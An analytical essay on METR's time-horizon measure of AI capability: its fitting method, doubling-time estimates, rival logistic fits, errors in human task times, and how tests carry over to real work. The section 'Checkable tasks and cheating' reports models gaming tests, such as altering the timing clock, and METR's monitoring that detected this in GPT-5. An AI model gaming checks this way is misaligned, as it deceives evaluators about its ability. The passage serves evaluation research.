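METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on test scores. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking the right file name from a list of four takes a person about three seconds, writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing financial trades takes eight hours.

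Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average attempted most of the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate where the team had no usable times. AI systems then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers recorded every attempt as a success or a failure. For each system, they fitted this curve:

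p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes people time t, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

Suppose a model solves 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones, so they fall 16-fold while the length rises 16-fold. That makes β equal to 1, and the curve crosses 50% at one hour. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the general formula for the task length at which the model succeeds with any probability p:

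length = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% success, this reproduces the 15-minute figure. For 99%, it gives about 36 seconds, but that figure comes from the shape of the curve, not from tests. Kwa, a lead author of the paper, estimated in a January 2026 note for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length.

The shape of the curve can also produce odd results. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve had to slope gently to allow for failures on short tasks, and a gentle slope also keeps the predicted success rate high on long ones. Without those failures, the curve fell more steeply and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

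A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI systems usually finish much faster. A model with that horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

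Unlike an index score, a time horizon has a true zero and ratios that don't depend on the unit. Two hours is twice one hour, whether measured in hours or minutes. It is therefore meaningful to say that the time horizon is growing exponentially, and METR's measurements have supported this claim over several years.

The ratios still depend on whose time is measured and on which tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make fixes in METR's own software projects as the people who maintained the code. If contractors always took ten times as long, using their times would make every horizon ten times longer without changing the growth rate. The growth rate would change if the gap widened or narrowed on longer tasks. METR acknowledged that enlarging its set of tasks in January 2026 slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. *Human vs Machine Mathematical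 Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculates horizons for a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and likewise treats them as summaries of one benchmark, not as fixed properties of a model.

### Twice the hours and twice the capability

In the example above, doubling the horizon from one hour to two without changing the slope doubles the odds of success on every task. The success rate rises from 50% to 67% on one-hour tasks, from 20% to 33% on four-hour tasks and from 94% to 97% on four-minute tasks. A team with mostly short tasks would barely notice the improvement. Kwa warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. A model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix.

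Lewis shows that if capability is measured in hours, the single update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. The 50% horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719, a gain of 426. Lewis concedes that Opus 4.6 was above the trend and that the estimate of its horizon is very uncertain, but any quantity that more than doubles between releases gives the same result.

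Counting doublings avoids this problem. The horizon grew by about 13 doublings from GPT-2, at two seconds, to Opus 4.5, and by another 1.3 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. That fits most people's impression of the two advances much better. But a scale that counts doublings is logarithmic, so a horizon that grows exponentially is a straight line on it. Anyone who wants to say that capability itself grows exponentially has to measure it in hours, and therefore accept that the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than the whole advance from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5.

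Lewis suggests that the exponential may arise because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. An adult recalls a multiplication table at once, but without the right training might need weeks of study to answer one question from a doctoral exam in mathematics. Research on how long people take to answer test questions is consistent with this, since the times tend to differ by multiples. If so, steady progress through harder tasks would appear as exponential growth in the hours those tasks take people. Each extra 6% of METR's tasks that a model solves corresponds to roughly one doubling of its horizon.

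This reinterprets METR's data without disputing it. So does the comparison with Epoch's index. When the index launched, Epoch found that a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A model that gained 15 points would have a horizon about eight times as long, so a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

### Equal multiples, unequal steps

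Counting doublings assumes that each one is the same size. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian allowed this relationship to curve. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it and how often, then compared the estimates with the human times.

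The relationship between how long a task takes a person and how difficult it is for AI was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3 minutes.

A small improvement can therefore carry a model across this region. If 4-minute and 15-minute tasks are about equally hard, a model slightly better at both can have a horizon almost four times as long. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes, was in the flat region, as were several models that followed it.

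Their curves predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than a straight-line version did, on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The differences for individual systems were usually inconclusive, so the evidence comes mainly from the pooled result. The flat stretch may also be partly due to METR's choice of tasks at those lengths.

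Nguyen and Fithian say their reanalysis doesn't challenge the overall exponential trend, but it raises a question about what METR's chart measures. They plotted each system's estimated ability instead of its horizon, rescaled the numbers to fit the same chart, and found that the points almost coincided with METR's. They suggest that METR's method may have been capturing ability on their difficulty scale all along. The trend on that scale is a straight line, but the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so "twice as able" has no meaning on it.

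Nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising at the same rate on longer tasks. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this task set. On tasks longer than these, difficulty could level off again, and horizons would then rise quickly with little improvement in the models. It could also rise steeply, and horizons would then stall even as models kept improving.

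### "5,000 times more capable than GPT-4"

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that societies should redesign their economies before advanced AI arrives. To show how fast AI is advancing, they write that if the trend continues, AI will be "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030". The multiple over GPT-5 is 200.

According to their supplementary notes, they took METR's 80% time horizons, divided each by GPT-4's, and fitted an exponential to ten models with "gpt" in their names, released between February 2019 and November 2025. The fitted horizon doubles about every seven months, and they extended the curve to the end of 2030. The 5,000 is the projected task length at that date divided by GPT-4's, or about 12 doublings.

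The projected 5,000-fold increase is easier to judge in hours. GPT-4's 50% horizon was about four minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter, which would put GPT-4's at 40 to 60 seconds. Multiplying that by 5,000 gives about 55 to 85 hours. By the end of 2030, then, AI is projected to succeed four times out of five on self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person one and a half to two working weeks. That would matter a great deal to employers of programmers, but few of them would call a person who can handle a two-week project 5,000 times more capable than one who can handle a one-minute task.

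Twelve doublings would be a rise of about 60 points on Epoch's index, if the rough conversion of five points per doubling held that far. That rise can't be expressed as "5,000 times" because the index has no true zero, so the 5,000 figure depends on the choice of scale.

O'Neill and colleagues also call the horizon a measure of "task difficulty", but Nguyen and Fithian's results undermine this. Among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, a range that covers almost four of the 12 doublings, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Separately, Jonas Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long. If they were too long by the same proportion for every model, correcting them would leave the ratio unchanged but shrink the 55 to 85 hours to a working day or less.

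O'Neill's team adds that it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. That is a fair caution about the data, but it doesn't address the paper's wording. Even if the trend held for every kind of work, it would show only that AI could complete tasks 5,000 times as long. The paper's case for preparing early requires only rapid progress, so it would still hold if the claim were worded more carefully.

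### Hours as a unit people care about

The best defence of time horizons is that people already measure work in hours, for example when they pay contractors or plan projects. If a contractor charges $80 an hour, a model that can complete eight-hour jobs can take on work worth $640 at a time, compared with $80 for a model limited to one-hour jobs. Vaintrob distrusts most charts of benchmark scores but is less wary of time horizons, because they estimate something that exists outside the test. Time horizons also put GPT-2 and models that can complete an eight-hour project on the same scale, which no single exam could do.

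This defence also doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Someone who accepts Lewis's suggestion that hours grow exponentially with difficulty can reply that employers pay for the hours. On this view, an exponential trend in task length matters whether or not any underlying ability is growing at the same rate.

The argument is strongest for work that resembles METR's tasks, which are self-contained, clearly specified and easy to check. It also has to account for METR's definition of a long task, which excludes collections of independent short ones. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them side by side. A longer horizon therefore lets a model attempt work that nobody can divide into independent parts, such as tracking down a fault where each repair reveals another. A model with a one-hour horizon could already attempt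 all of a client's eight-hour job if it consisted of eight separate one-hour jobs.

A task's price can also fail to track its length. OpenAI built a test from freelance programming jobs with real fees, and found that a job's fee did not correlate with a model's success rate. Kwa, who expected fees to be a decent proxy for engineers' hours, doesn't know why. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and for that work a 50% horizon is little help. Hours also stop being a usable unit for the hardest problems, since nobody can say how many an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity.

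Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

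## The trend in the length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon is the best test of the fourth premise, that ability grows exponentially on a meaningful scale. The measure has a true zero, and METR's results cover models going back to 2019. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, the horizon has grown roughly exponentially over that period, and faster since about 2024. Some researchers argue that the same measurements fit a curve that is about to level off.

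### A trend over time, not a scaling law

Researchers measure a scaling law within one model family, changing only the scale. METR instead fits its trend line to task length by release date, using models that were the best available when they came out, from GPT-2 to recent systems from several companies. Between these models, developers changed the design, the training text, the later training and the software around the model, as well as the compute. The slope combines all these changes, so it can't show what ten times the compute alone would achieve.

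It is hard to extract a scaling law from the chart because the exponent depends on how compute is measured. If horizons grow tenfold a year while training compute grows fivefold, the horizon seems to rise as compute to the power 1.4. If effective compute is growing 15-fold a year, as estimated earlier, the exponent for effective compute is only 0.85. Nobody has measured either exponent in a controlled experiment, and both would change if developers changed how they divide their effort between compute and better methods.

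METR does not use release dates to calculate a model's horizon, so the exponential growth is an empirical result rather than an assumption of the method, as Nguyen and Fithian point out.

### From seven months to 3.6 months

Kwa and colleagues drew the 170 tasks in their March 2025 study from three collections. HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. RE-Bench consists of open-ended research engineering problems meant to take an expert about eight hours each. The third collection has 66 short tasks typical of everyday software work, which the team needed because the oldest models could complete almost nothing longer.

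For the best models released between early 2019 and March 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. An exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. The team projected that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month.

In January 2026, METR revised its task set in *Time Horizon 1.1*, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53, bringing the total to 228. It also re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models.

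| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row hardly changed because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest models, which it could not easily rerun. In the other rows, estimated growth became faster, even though most of the models were in both sets. On the revised tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

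METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour.

Whether task length doubles every seven months or every 3.6 months makes a large practical difference. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours, requires a little over seven doublings. That takes 4.3 years at the slower rate and 2.2 years at the faster one.

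The successive figures do not show a steady acceleration, though. The November doubling time, about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR reported in January for models released since 2024. The two figures come from different tasks and models, and estimates over short periods depend heavily on a few releases. The data support the claim that the pace has been faster since about 2024 much more strongly than any claim about how the pace has changed since then.

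Results were weaker on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems for METR's researchers to use, and METR's staff judged none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Models have still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar".

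### The case for a levelling curve

In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania challenged the exponential reading. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted METR's horizons with a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and levels off at a ceiling:

h = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here h is the horizon at time t, K is the ceiling, r sets the speed of growth and t₀ is the date of the inflection point, where growth in hours per year is fastest. The analysis used 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The best fit put the inflection on 6 June 2025. In its original paper, METR had considered a logistic curve but set it aside because its own fit put the inflection far in the future.

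Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for growth to level off. They treat the ability to reason at length before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, as a separate technology that multiplies what the underlying model can do:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution, and the reasoning term is zero for models without this training. Base and reasoning ability follow separate logistic curves. In the fitted version, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning ability was projected to pass its own in June 2026.

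A product of S-curves can look exponential for a long time. Suppose a base model's horizon climbs to ten minutes and stops. If reasoning then multiplies it by 2, 4, 8 and 16 over the next four periods, the horizon still doubles every period and reaches 160 minutes. Someone who saw only the total could not tell that one source of growth had run out. Ge and colleagues proved that the product of any number of logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially at first, that its growth rate falls as each curve levels off, and that it flattens after the last one. On this view, METR's trend continues only if a new breakthrough arrives before the gains from the previous one run out. Breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, but another is not guaranteed.

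They then compared several curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between each curve and METR's horizons. Taking the square root of each error converts it back to minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
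| Base × reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic's clear lead in the table does not come from a fair comparison, because the curves were fitted by different criteria. Ge and colleagues chose the single logistic by minimising exactly the error in the table, whereas METR chose its exponential by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues fitted the three combined models to the results of individual tasks. The model in the last row, a product of base and reasoning exponentials, can match METR's curve almost perfectly if γ₂ is close to zero, so the shape of the curve can't explain why its error is eight times as large. The difference comes from the fitting criterion. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they measured all the errors on the same data they used for fitting.

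### Hours or their logarithms

Suppose an early model has a horizon of 4 minutes, a later one has a horizon of 200 minutes, and two curves each miss one of these values.

| | Measured | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 4 minutes |
| Later model | 200 minutes | 200 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Sum of squared errors, in minutes | | 9 | 400 |
| Sum of squared errors, in doublings | | 4 | 0.02 |

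Curve A is off by only 3 minutes and curve B by 20, so curve A is far better when error is measured in minutes. Measuring error in doublings, which are base-2 logarithms, makes curve B far better, because it is off by a tenth while curve A is off by a factor of four.

A fit in raw minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the most recent models. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, and a curve that put it at one minute would be wrong by a factor of 30, but the error would barely affect the overall fit. Any curve that stays near zero until 2024 and then follows the last few points will fit well. Those points happened to rise in nearly a straight line, as a logistic curve does near its inflection. A fit to logarithms gives a doubling in 2020 as much weight as a doubling in 2025, so it tests whether the horizon kept growing by a constant factor over the whole period, and an exponential passes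 that test easily.

Neither choice is wrong in itself. Least-squares fitting works best when the measurements are about equally uncertain on the scale where the errors are squared, and METR's published intervals help to identify that scale. On the revised tasks, an early version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.9, and Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The second interval is about a hundred times as wide as the first in minutes, but the two are nearly the same as ratios, roughly a factor of two in each direction. This favours the logarithmic fit. A fit in minutes would treat a 20-minute miss on a recent model as more serious than a fourfold miss on GPT-4, although the recent measurements aren't precise to within 20 minutes.

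If recent growth matters more for the near future than growth in 2020 does, that is a reason to fit only recent models rather than to use raw hours. METR found a shorter doubling time for those models.

### The ceiling and the models that passed it

Ge and colleagues do not give a number for the ceiling, but their inflection date implies one. At t = t₀, the exponent in the logistic formula is zero, so h = K / 2 and the ceiling, K, is twice the horizon at the inflection.

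On METR's original tasks, o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released in July, had one of 109 minutes. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, so the ceiling is twice that, or about 206 minutes.

METR had already published a longer horizon in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, when it estimated 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the same set of tasks. Ge and colleagues' list of models stops just before Opus 4.5. That estimate alone did not rule out the ceiling, because its interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

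The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, exceeded the ceiling much more clearly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had by then switched to the revised tasks, on which recent models score higher. But even if the ceiling rises by 55%, the largest increase for any model in the revision, it reaches only 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had reported a horizon of 27 hours on harder tasks, almost eight times the original ceiling.

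The model that multiplies base and reasoning ability does a little better because its forecast is less specific. It tracks METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens. The November update showed no flattening, but only a few months had passed since the two forecasts were supposed to diverge. METR's seven-month doubling trend was also wrong, but it was too low, not too high as Ge and colleagues feared. Starting from one hour in March 2025, it gives about seven hours for November 2026.

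### Higher ceilings still fit

The failure of one logistic curve doesn't prove that growth is exponential. A logistic curve with a higher ceiling reaches its inflection point later, and well before that point it is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. The table compares a hypothetical exponential, which is at 27 hours today and grows tenfold a year, with logistic curves that had the same early growth but different ceilings.

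| Ceiling | Today | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 hours | 270 | 2,700 | 27,000 |
| 10,000 hours | 26.9 | 263 | 2,126 | 7,297 |
| 1,000 hours | 26.3 | 213 | 730 | 964 |
| 100 hours | 21.3 | 73 | 96 | 99.6 |

The curves' values for today differ by at most about a fifth, and METR's estimates for recent models are uncertain by a factor of two or more, so no present measurement could distinguish the curves. After three years, the highest curve is about 270 times the lowest.

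METR says it did not fit a logistic curve because, with data only from the left side of an S-curve, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. That is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, including the one implied by Ge and colleagues' fit, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

Moss reached a similar conclusion from the revised data. Four reasonable curves fitted the observed success rates with nearly identical accuracy but gave very different forecasts. Ge and colleagues' central claim, that the data up to 2025 could not rule out a plateau, is therefore sound. They also called continued exponential growth plausible and offered their fit as a competing hypothesis, so it would be a mistake to treat its inflection date of June 2025 as a finding.

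The measurements show that the length of tasks AI can complete grew close to exponentially up to late 2026, with no visible slowdown. Whether this growth continues depends on what drives it, and the shape of the curve so far gives little evidence about that.

### How errors in human times affect the trend

To calculate time horizons, METR uses the time humans take to complete each task. It treats these times as exact, although most come from only a few attempts and leave out people who failed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation and published the code.

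The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less stable:

- Including the uncertainty in the human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

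The doubling time is stable because multiplying every human time by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. The factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, it changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months. A tenfold error would change it by about a year.

ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which could distort METR's estimate of the growth rate. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than a typical professional would need, and METR has underestimated both the horizons of recent models and how fast horizons have grown. Outsiders can't test for this error without more data from METR.

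The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more than any of the errors in this check. METR's January revision shortened the doubling time by about a fifth for models released since 2023, and by nearly as much for those released since 2024. The 10% figure reflects only errors in timing people on a given set of tasks, so it doesn't show that another reasonable set would give the same doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of under three months on SWE-Bench Verified, a separate test made from real software fixes, though the human times for that test were estimates.

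### Too few long tasks

The data are weakest for the most recent models. Of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 revision, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. The times for the other 26 are estimates. When the best models succeed at most of the tasks, their horizons depend on a few failures and on how METR handles them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the fitting method cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

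In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, one participant noted that the interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from under two hours to over 20, and said there wasn't enough data to draw reliable conclusions. Another replied that many different curves relating success to task length produce the same exponential trend. Both are right, because one horizon estimate can be badly wrong while the trend line through a dozen barely moves, as long as the errors in the recent estimates aren't all in the same direction.

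Longer tasks are expensive to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost over a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. If horizons double every 3.6 months, doubling the length of the tasks keeps the set useful for only 3.6 more months. METR's new tasks extend the range, but most of their human times are again estimates, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

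Cotra's forecasts show how hard it has become to judge the best models. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours for tasks like METR's, but doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure it. The November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the first guess, but Kinniment and colleagues measured it on harder tasks, so the second guess may have been right for the kind of task Cotra had in mind.

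### Checkable tasks and cheating

METR uses tasks that a program can score, which makes measurement possible but also favours the work that developers can most easily train their models to do. Reinforcement learning requires a quick and reliable way to recognise success, and a test that checks whether code runs correctly can be used for both training and evaluation.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures and noted that all three focus mainly on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no comparable acceleration on WeirdML, a test in which models work without external tools. Epoch might have missed a change on WeirdML because it had only about a year of results from before the first reasoning models.

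METR has found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, though the length of task AI can complete varies widely between them, so the growth isn't limited to software. But most of those tests also have checkable answers. For work that needs judgement, METR has too few tasks and too short a record to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the November update, expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish. AI has improved from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it, but two verbal grades aren't enough to show whether that growth is exponential.

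Models also sometimes pass a test without doing the task. A model told to make code run faster, for example, might alter the clock that measures the speed. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that automated monitoring of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. METR now uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious attempts in every evaluation, and several people review each case before changing a score. In the January revision, METR also repaired or dropped tasks that were easy to cheat on.

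Undetected cheating makes a model's estimated time horizon too long. If newer models cheat more often or hide it better, it also makes growth look too fast. Counting every detected case as a failure could have the opposite effect, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without it. No published estimate of METR's doubling time separates these effects, which matter most on long tasks, where there are more opportunities for shortcuts and fewer results to average over.

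### Why growth sped up after 2024

Different explanations of the faster pace lead to different expectations about what happens next, even though each fits the line up to now.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January revision, attributes the faster growth to a one-off expansion of reinforcement learning. Horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year after that. Developers had previously used little compute for this stage of training, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total compute. If reinforcement learning went from 1% of training compute to 50% in two years, while total compute grew fivefold a year, compute for reinforcement learning would grow 1,250-fold, or about 35-fold a year. After that, it could grow little faster than the total. The essay therefore predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026 the slowdown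 had not appeared in METR's results, but the prediction also covers 2027.

The early gains from expanding reinforcement learning were less dramatic than some people had expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls thinking that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring horizons of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt estimated doubling times of about 135 days in 2025 and 185 in 2024, compared with about 210 over the longer record, and saw no very large jumps. This is evidence against a sudden leap from one expansion, but it is consistent with a gradual gain over several years, which would also take longer to run out.

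Ge and colleagues give reasoning a similar role but make a stronger prediction. In their model, horizons stop growing once reasoning has matured, because base ability has already levelled off. In the reinforcement-learning account, horizons keep growing at roughly the old rate. A fall from tenfold to threefold growth a year would therefore support *METR Time Horizons* and contradict Ge and colleagues, although both predict a slowdown.

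AI's contribution to research could keep growth fast or make it faster. In its assessment of Anthropic, described earlier, METR tentatively attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI assistance, but gave other causes a larger role in late 2025. AI assistance therefore doesn't explain the change that began in 2024 well, but it explains growth since then much better. It may have become the main cause of growth as gains from reinforcement learning became harder to find, in which case the trend could look smooth even though its cause changed.

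METR's two November publications are in some tension. If the pace of improvement at Anthropic had doubled since October 2025, the doubling time of its models' horizons should have roughly halved, assuming that equal steps on the capability index still mean equal numbers of doublings. But the public trend, a doubling every 3.6 months, is no faster than METR's January estimate for models released since 2024. The two results can be reconciled, because the Anthropic study included unreleased models, METR's estimate for all developers was lower, and a line fitted across both periods would blur a recent change. Still, the public horizons alone do not show a second acceleration.

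Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if AI assistance explains less of the speedup than METR thinks, a given amount of research effort must have produced more progress than people had assumed. Some recent progress came from methods such as reinforcement learning that made models easier to improve. Greater progress from the same effort also strengthens the feedback loop of AI improving AI, so people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration still have to revise part of their view. Davidson regards the evidence as a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect a runaway acceleration after that, because shortages of compute for experiments could still slow it.

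Part of the speedup may also come from what METR measures. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes would have made horizons rise unusually fast as models passed through it, mostly in 2023 and 2024. If this were the only cause, growth should have slowed once the best models passed 30 minutes, but it did not.

If developers' focus on checkable tasks is the main cause, the gap between AI performance on those tasks and on work that needs judgement should keep widening while that focus lasts. If better general methods or faster research are responsible, judgement should improve at a similar pace, perhaps after a delay. METR's first results on judgement are compatible with either explanation, since models have improved within a year but the newest are still behind people.

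## From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check most of the results, but a lot of paid work comes with incomplete instructions and needs a person to judge the result. The fifth premise is that ability on tests carries over to this kind of work. Evidence from software projects and from inside AI companies suggests that it carries over only partly. It is much harder to tell whether ability at real work is also growing more slowly than test scores.

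### Why passing a test isn't enough

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares two ways of judging code. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to resolve issues in open-source software projects, and its code passed the automatic tests for 38% of them, give or take 19 points. METR's reviewers then judged whether a project could accept the code as it stood. They checked that the core function worked, that the agent's own tests and documentation were adequate, and that the code was tidy enough for others to maintain. A serious fault on any of these counted as a failure. METR concluded that the automatic tests had overestimated the agent's ability.

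A benchmark task also has a clear goal. A programmer whose manager asks for "a faster settings page" has to find out which users are complaining, what they are doing when the page slows down, and which other parts of the product depend on the code. Mistakes in real work can also harm people in a way that failing a benchmark doesn't, since an error in a payroll program can leave hundreds of people with the wrong pay.

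Developers can raise a benchmark score without making a model more useful. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified because scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI later reported that the top score on that benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### What success rate a job needs

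A model that succeeds half the time can be very useful or useless, depending on how easily people can catch its mistakes. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, and instructing the model and checking its answer takes c hours. If the person redoes every failed task by hand, the average time per task is c + (1 − p) × T, where p is the success rate. Delegating saves time when p is greater than c/T.

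If nobody checks the work and each mistake takes E hours to fix later, delegating saves time only when p is greater than 1 − T/E. For a two-hour task, this gives the following thresholds.

| Situation | Success rate needed to save time |
|---|---|
| Instructing and checking take 15 minutes | 12.5% |
| Instructing and checking take 1 hour | 50% |
| Instructing and checking take 90 minutes | 75% |
| No checking, a mistake costs 20 hours | 90% |
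| No checking, a mistake costs 200 hours | 99% |

OpenAI's use of coding agents to investigate slow software is near the top of the table. According to Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026), over about three months the agents ran more than 1,700 investigations into changes that had made ChatGPT slower. They found the cause in more than 600 cases and then proposed a fix in about 400. Engineers shipped only about 15 of those fixes exactly as the agents wrote them, though the agents' suggestions influenced or matched about 50 of the fixes that shipped. An agent that finds the cause a third of the time still saves work if engineers can confirm a diagnosis faster than they can make one.

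A 50% time horizon is of little use for judging jobs near the bottom of the table. Epoch AI pointed out that the best horizon in early 2025 was about an hour at 50% success but about 15 minutes at 80%, and that real tasks often need 95% or more. On METR's curve, the horizon at 95% would be about three minutes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% a low bar and objects that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. Such data would be hard to get with the present tasks. A LessWrong commenter replying to George Adams noted that a proper measurement would take something like 1,000 different one-minute tasks, because running 40 tasks 25 times each could easily miss the one kind of task the model fails at.

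### METR's trials with software developers

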